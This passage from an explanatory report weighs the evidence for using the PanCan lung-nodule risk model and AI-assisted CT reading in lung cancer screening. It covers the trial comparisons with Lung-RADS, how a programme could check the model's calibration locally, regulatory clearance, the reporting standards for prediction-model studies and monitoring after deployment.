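The international trial also allows a comparison with Lung-RADS version 1.1. Medical Xpress' *PanCan nodule management protocol found more effective than LungRADSv1.1 method* (2024) reports that the PanCan rules sent 2.8% of participants for diagnostic tests after the first scan, while the Lung-RADS rules would have sent 7.4%. Cancer was present in 48.0% of the PanCan group and 18.1% of the Lung-RADS group. By calculation, each group included about 60 people with cancer, out of roughly 126 people for PanCan and 333 for Lung-RADS. The PanCan rules therefore spared about 200 people a referral, apparently without reducing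 the number of people with cancer who were referred straight away.

This is the best evidence available for acting on the score, but it has limits. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two sets of rules. Doctors followed the PanCan protocol, and the researchers worked out what Lung-RADS would have recommended. Radiologists could also refer someone whose score was low, so the results partly reflect their judgment. Annette McWilliams, who led the model's development, presented the results, and the comparison used a version of Lung-RADS that the 2022 version has replaced.

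Of the 109 cancers diagnosed within two years, 18 were in people whom the protocol did not recall for one or two years. Whether the delay allowed any of these cancers to spread matters more than the number of referrals, but the published figures don't include their stages.

SUMMIT, a large British screening study, provides a second kind of prospective evidence. *Delivering low-dose CT screening for lung cancer* describes its protocol, which adapts the British Thoracic Society's rules by changing how the PanCan score is used and setting a minimum size of 200 cubic millimetres for referral. The French cancer institute's bulletin (Institut national du cancer, 2025) reproduces the results. Over 12 months, the protocol identified 261 of 269 people with cancer (97.0%) and correctly cleared 95.2% of those without it. Of 241 operations, 28 (11.6%) removed benign lesions. A protocol that includes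 the score can therefore work well on a large scale, but these results don't show how much the score contributed, because size and growth rules determined much of the classification.

Randomised evidence on AI is only beginning. Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials, lists a trial that will compare AI-assisted with ordinary reading of screening scans in 1,120 people. It was not yet recruiting when listed. Its planned outcomes include deaths from lung cancer, but if cancer is as common as in the first round of the NLST, the first round of scans will find about 12 cancers across the whole trial. The NLST needed more than 53,000 people to show a 20% reduction in lung cancer deaths.

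McNulty (2026), in *AI-assisted nodule detection could boost early lung cancer diagnosis*, describes a pilot at six European hospitals that focused more on finding nodules than on scoring them. The pilot combined detection software with a clinic where staff tracked each patient's follow-up. Early lung cancer was found in 1.6% of flagged patients. This figure doesn't separate the software's effect from the clinic's, and many of these cancers might have been found anyway.

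### Using the score now or testing it first

Supporters of using the PanCan model now can argue that programmes have to manage nodules somehow, and that the alternatives, rules based on size, also have weaknesses. On the Danish nodules, without information about growth, the PanCan model had an AUC of 0.874, compared with 0.813 for Lung-RADS and 0.836 for the rules of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American guideline body. Lam and colleagues cite a CADTH review in which the PanCan protocol had better specificity and predictive value than Lung-RADS in six studies and similar accuracy in three.

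Most decisions also have modest stakes. A score of 5% instead of 7% changes the date of the next scan but doesn't send anyone to surgery, and a radiologist who finds a nodule's appearance suspicious can overrule the score. Requiring randomised trials first would leave programmes with less-tested rules for a decade or more, since deaths from lung cancer take years to accumulate.

Those who want to check a model locally before using it also have a good case. A poorly calibrated model fails without anyone noticing, because a patient told to return in a year looks the same whether the score was right or wrong. Radiologists who override the model also mostly correct scores that are too low. They will refer a worrying nodule with a low score, but may be reluctant to leave alone a harmless-looking one with a high score, so some unnecessary tests will remain. Every accuracy figure from a past trial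 was also measured with readers and scanners that the new programme doesn't have.

Much of this disagreement depends on which model is being discussed and what it will decide. For the PanCan model on baseline scans, where radiologists can overrule it and the score mainly sets the date of the next scan, the international trial has already provided much of the evidence the sceptics ask for. The model can then be checked locally while it is in use. The sceptics have a stronger case about deep-learning classifiers. They also have a stronger case about any rule that would let a low score cancel a follow-up scan that current rules require, because a wrong score would then cancel the scan that would have revealed the error.

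A local check need not be large to catch a big error in predicted risk. In the NLST, the PanCan model's predicted risks averaged 4% against a cancer rate of 2.8%. If a programme's predictions were equally inflated, the model would have predicted about 71 cancers by the time doctors had found 50, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Finding 50 cancers would take around 1,800 scored nodules and two years of follow-up. Checking sensitivity is harder, because measuring a sensitivity of about 92% to within five percentage points either way takes more than 110 cancers, or about 10,000 nodules at the German cancer rate.

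### Clearance, reporting standards and monitoring in 2026

Regulatory approval does not establish what threshold suits a hospital's own patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration clears much imaging software if the maker shows that it is about as safe and effective as a product already on sale. The maker need not show that patients live longer. The agency cleared Optellum's nodule software by this route in 2021. In Europe, software that informs diagnosis needs a CE mark, and its maker must keep collecting safety and performance data after sale.

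Guideline bodies have been slower to adopt deep learning models than equations. Schroeder and colleagues left deep learning models out of their comparison because clinical organisations did not recommend them and few hospitals used them. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR/CSTR Practice Guideline on CT Screening for Lung Cancer* (2025) does cover the use of AI tools to sort nodules by risk. The English protocol allows software to help find nodules, alongside a radiologist or as a second reader, and requires fewer than two false positives per scan. The protocol's referral rule still uses the PanCan equation.

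TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, updates the TRIPOD reporting guideline with a 27-item checklist for studies of prediction models using regression or machine learning. Researchers who follow it report calibration, discrimination, and results for important subgroups. Its companion tool, PROBAST+AI (2025), helps reviewers judge how likely a study's design is to bias its results. Neither sets a minimum performance, so a fully compliant paper can describe a poor model. Adoption also takes time. Schroeder and colleagues submitted their study in April 2025 and followed STROBE, a general checklist for observational research.

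Monitoring after deployment is the least developed part. Australia has the clearest plan. Radiologists there submit structured reports to a national register, and the health department is developing performance indicators from them. A research group set up by Cancer Australia will study the nodule protocol, and the government has promised to evaluate the whole programme after two years, in about mid-2027.

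A programme can check how its participants are distributed across risk bands long before cancer outcomes are known. In the international trial, 75% of participants fell in the lowest PanCan band, 14% in the next, about 8% in the third and 3% in the highest. If a programme with similar participants finds 15% in the third band, or its own figure jumps in the month after a software update, the measurements or the patients have probably changed.
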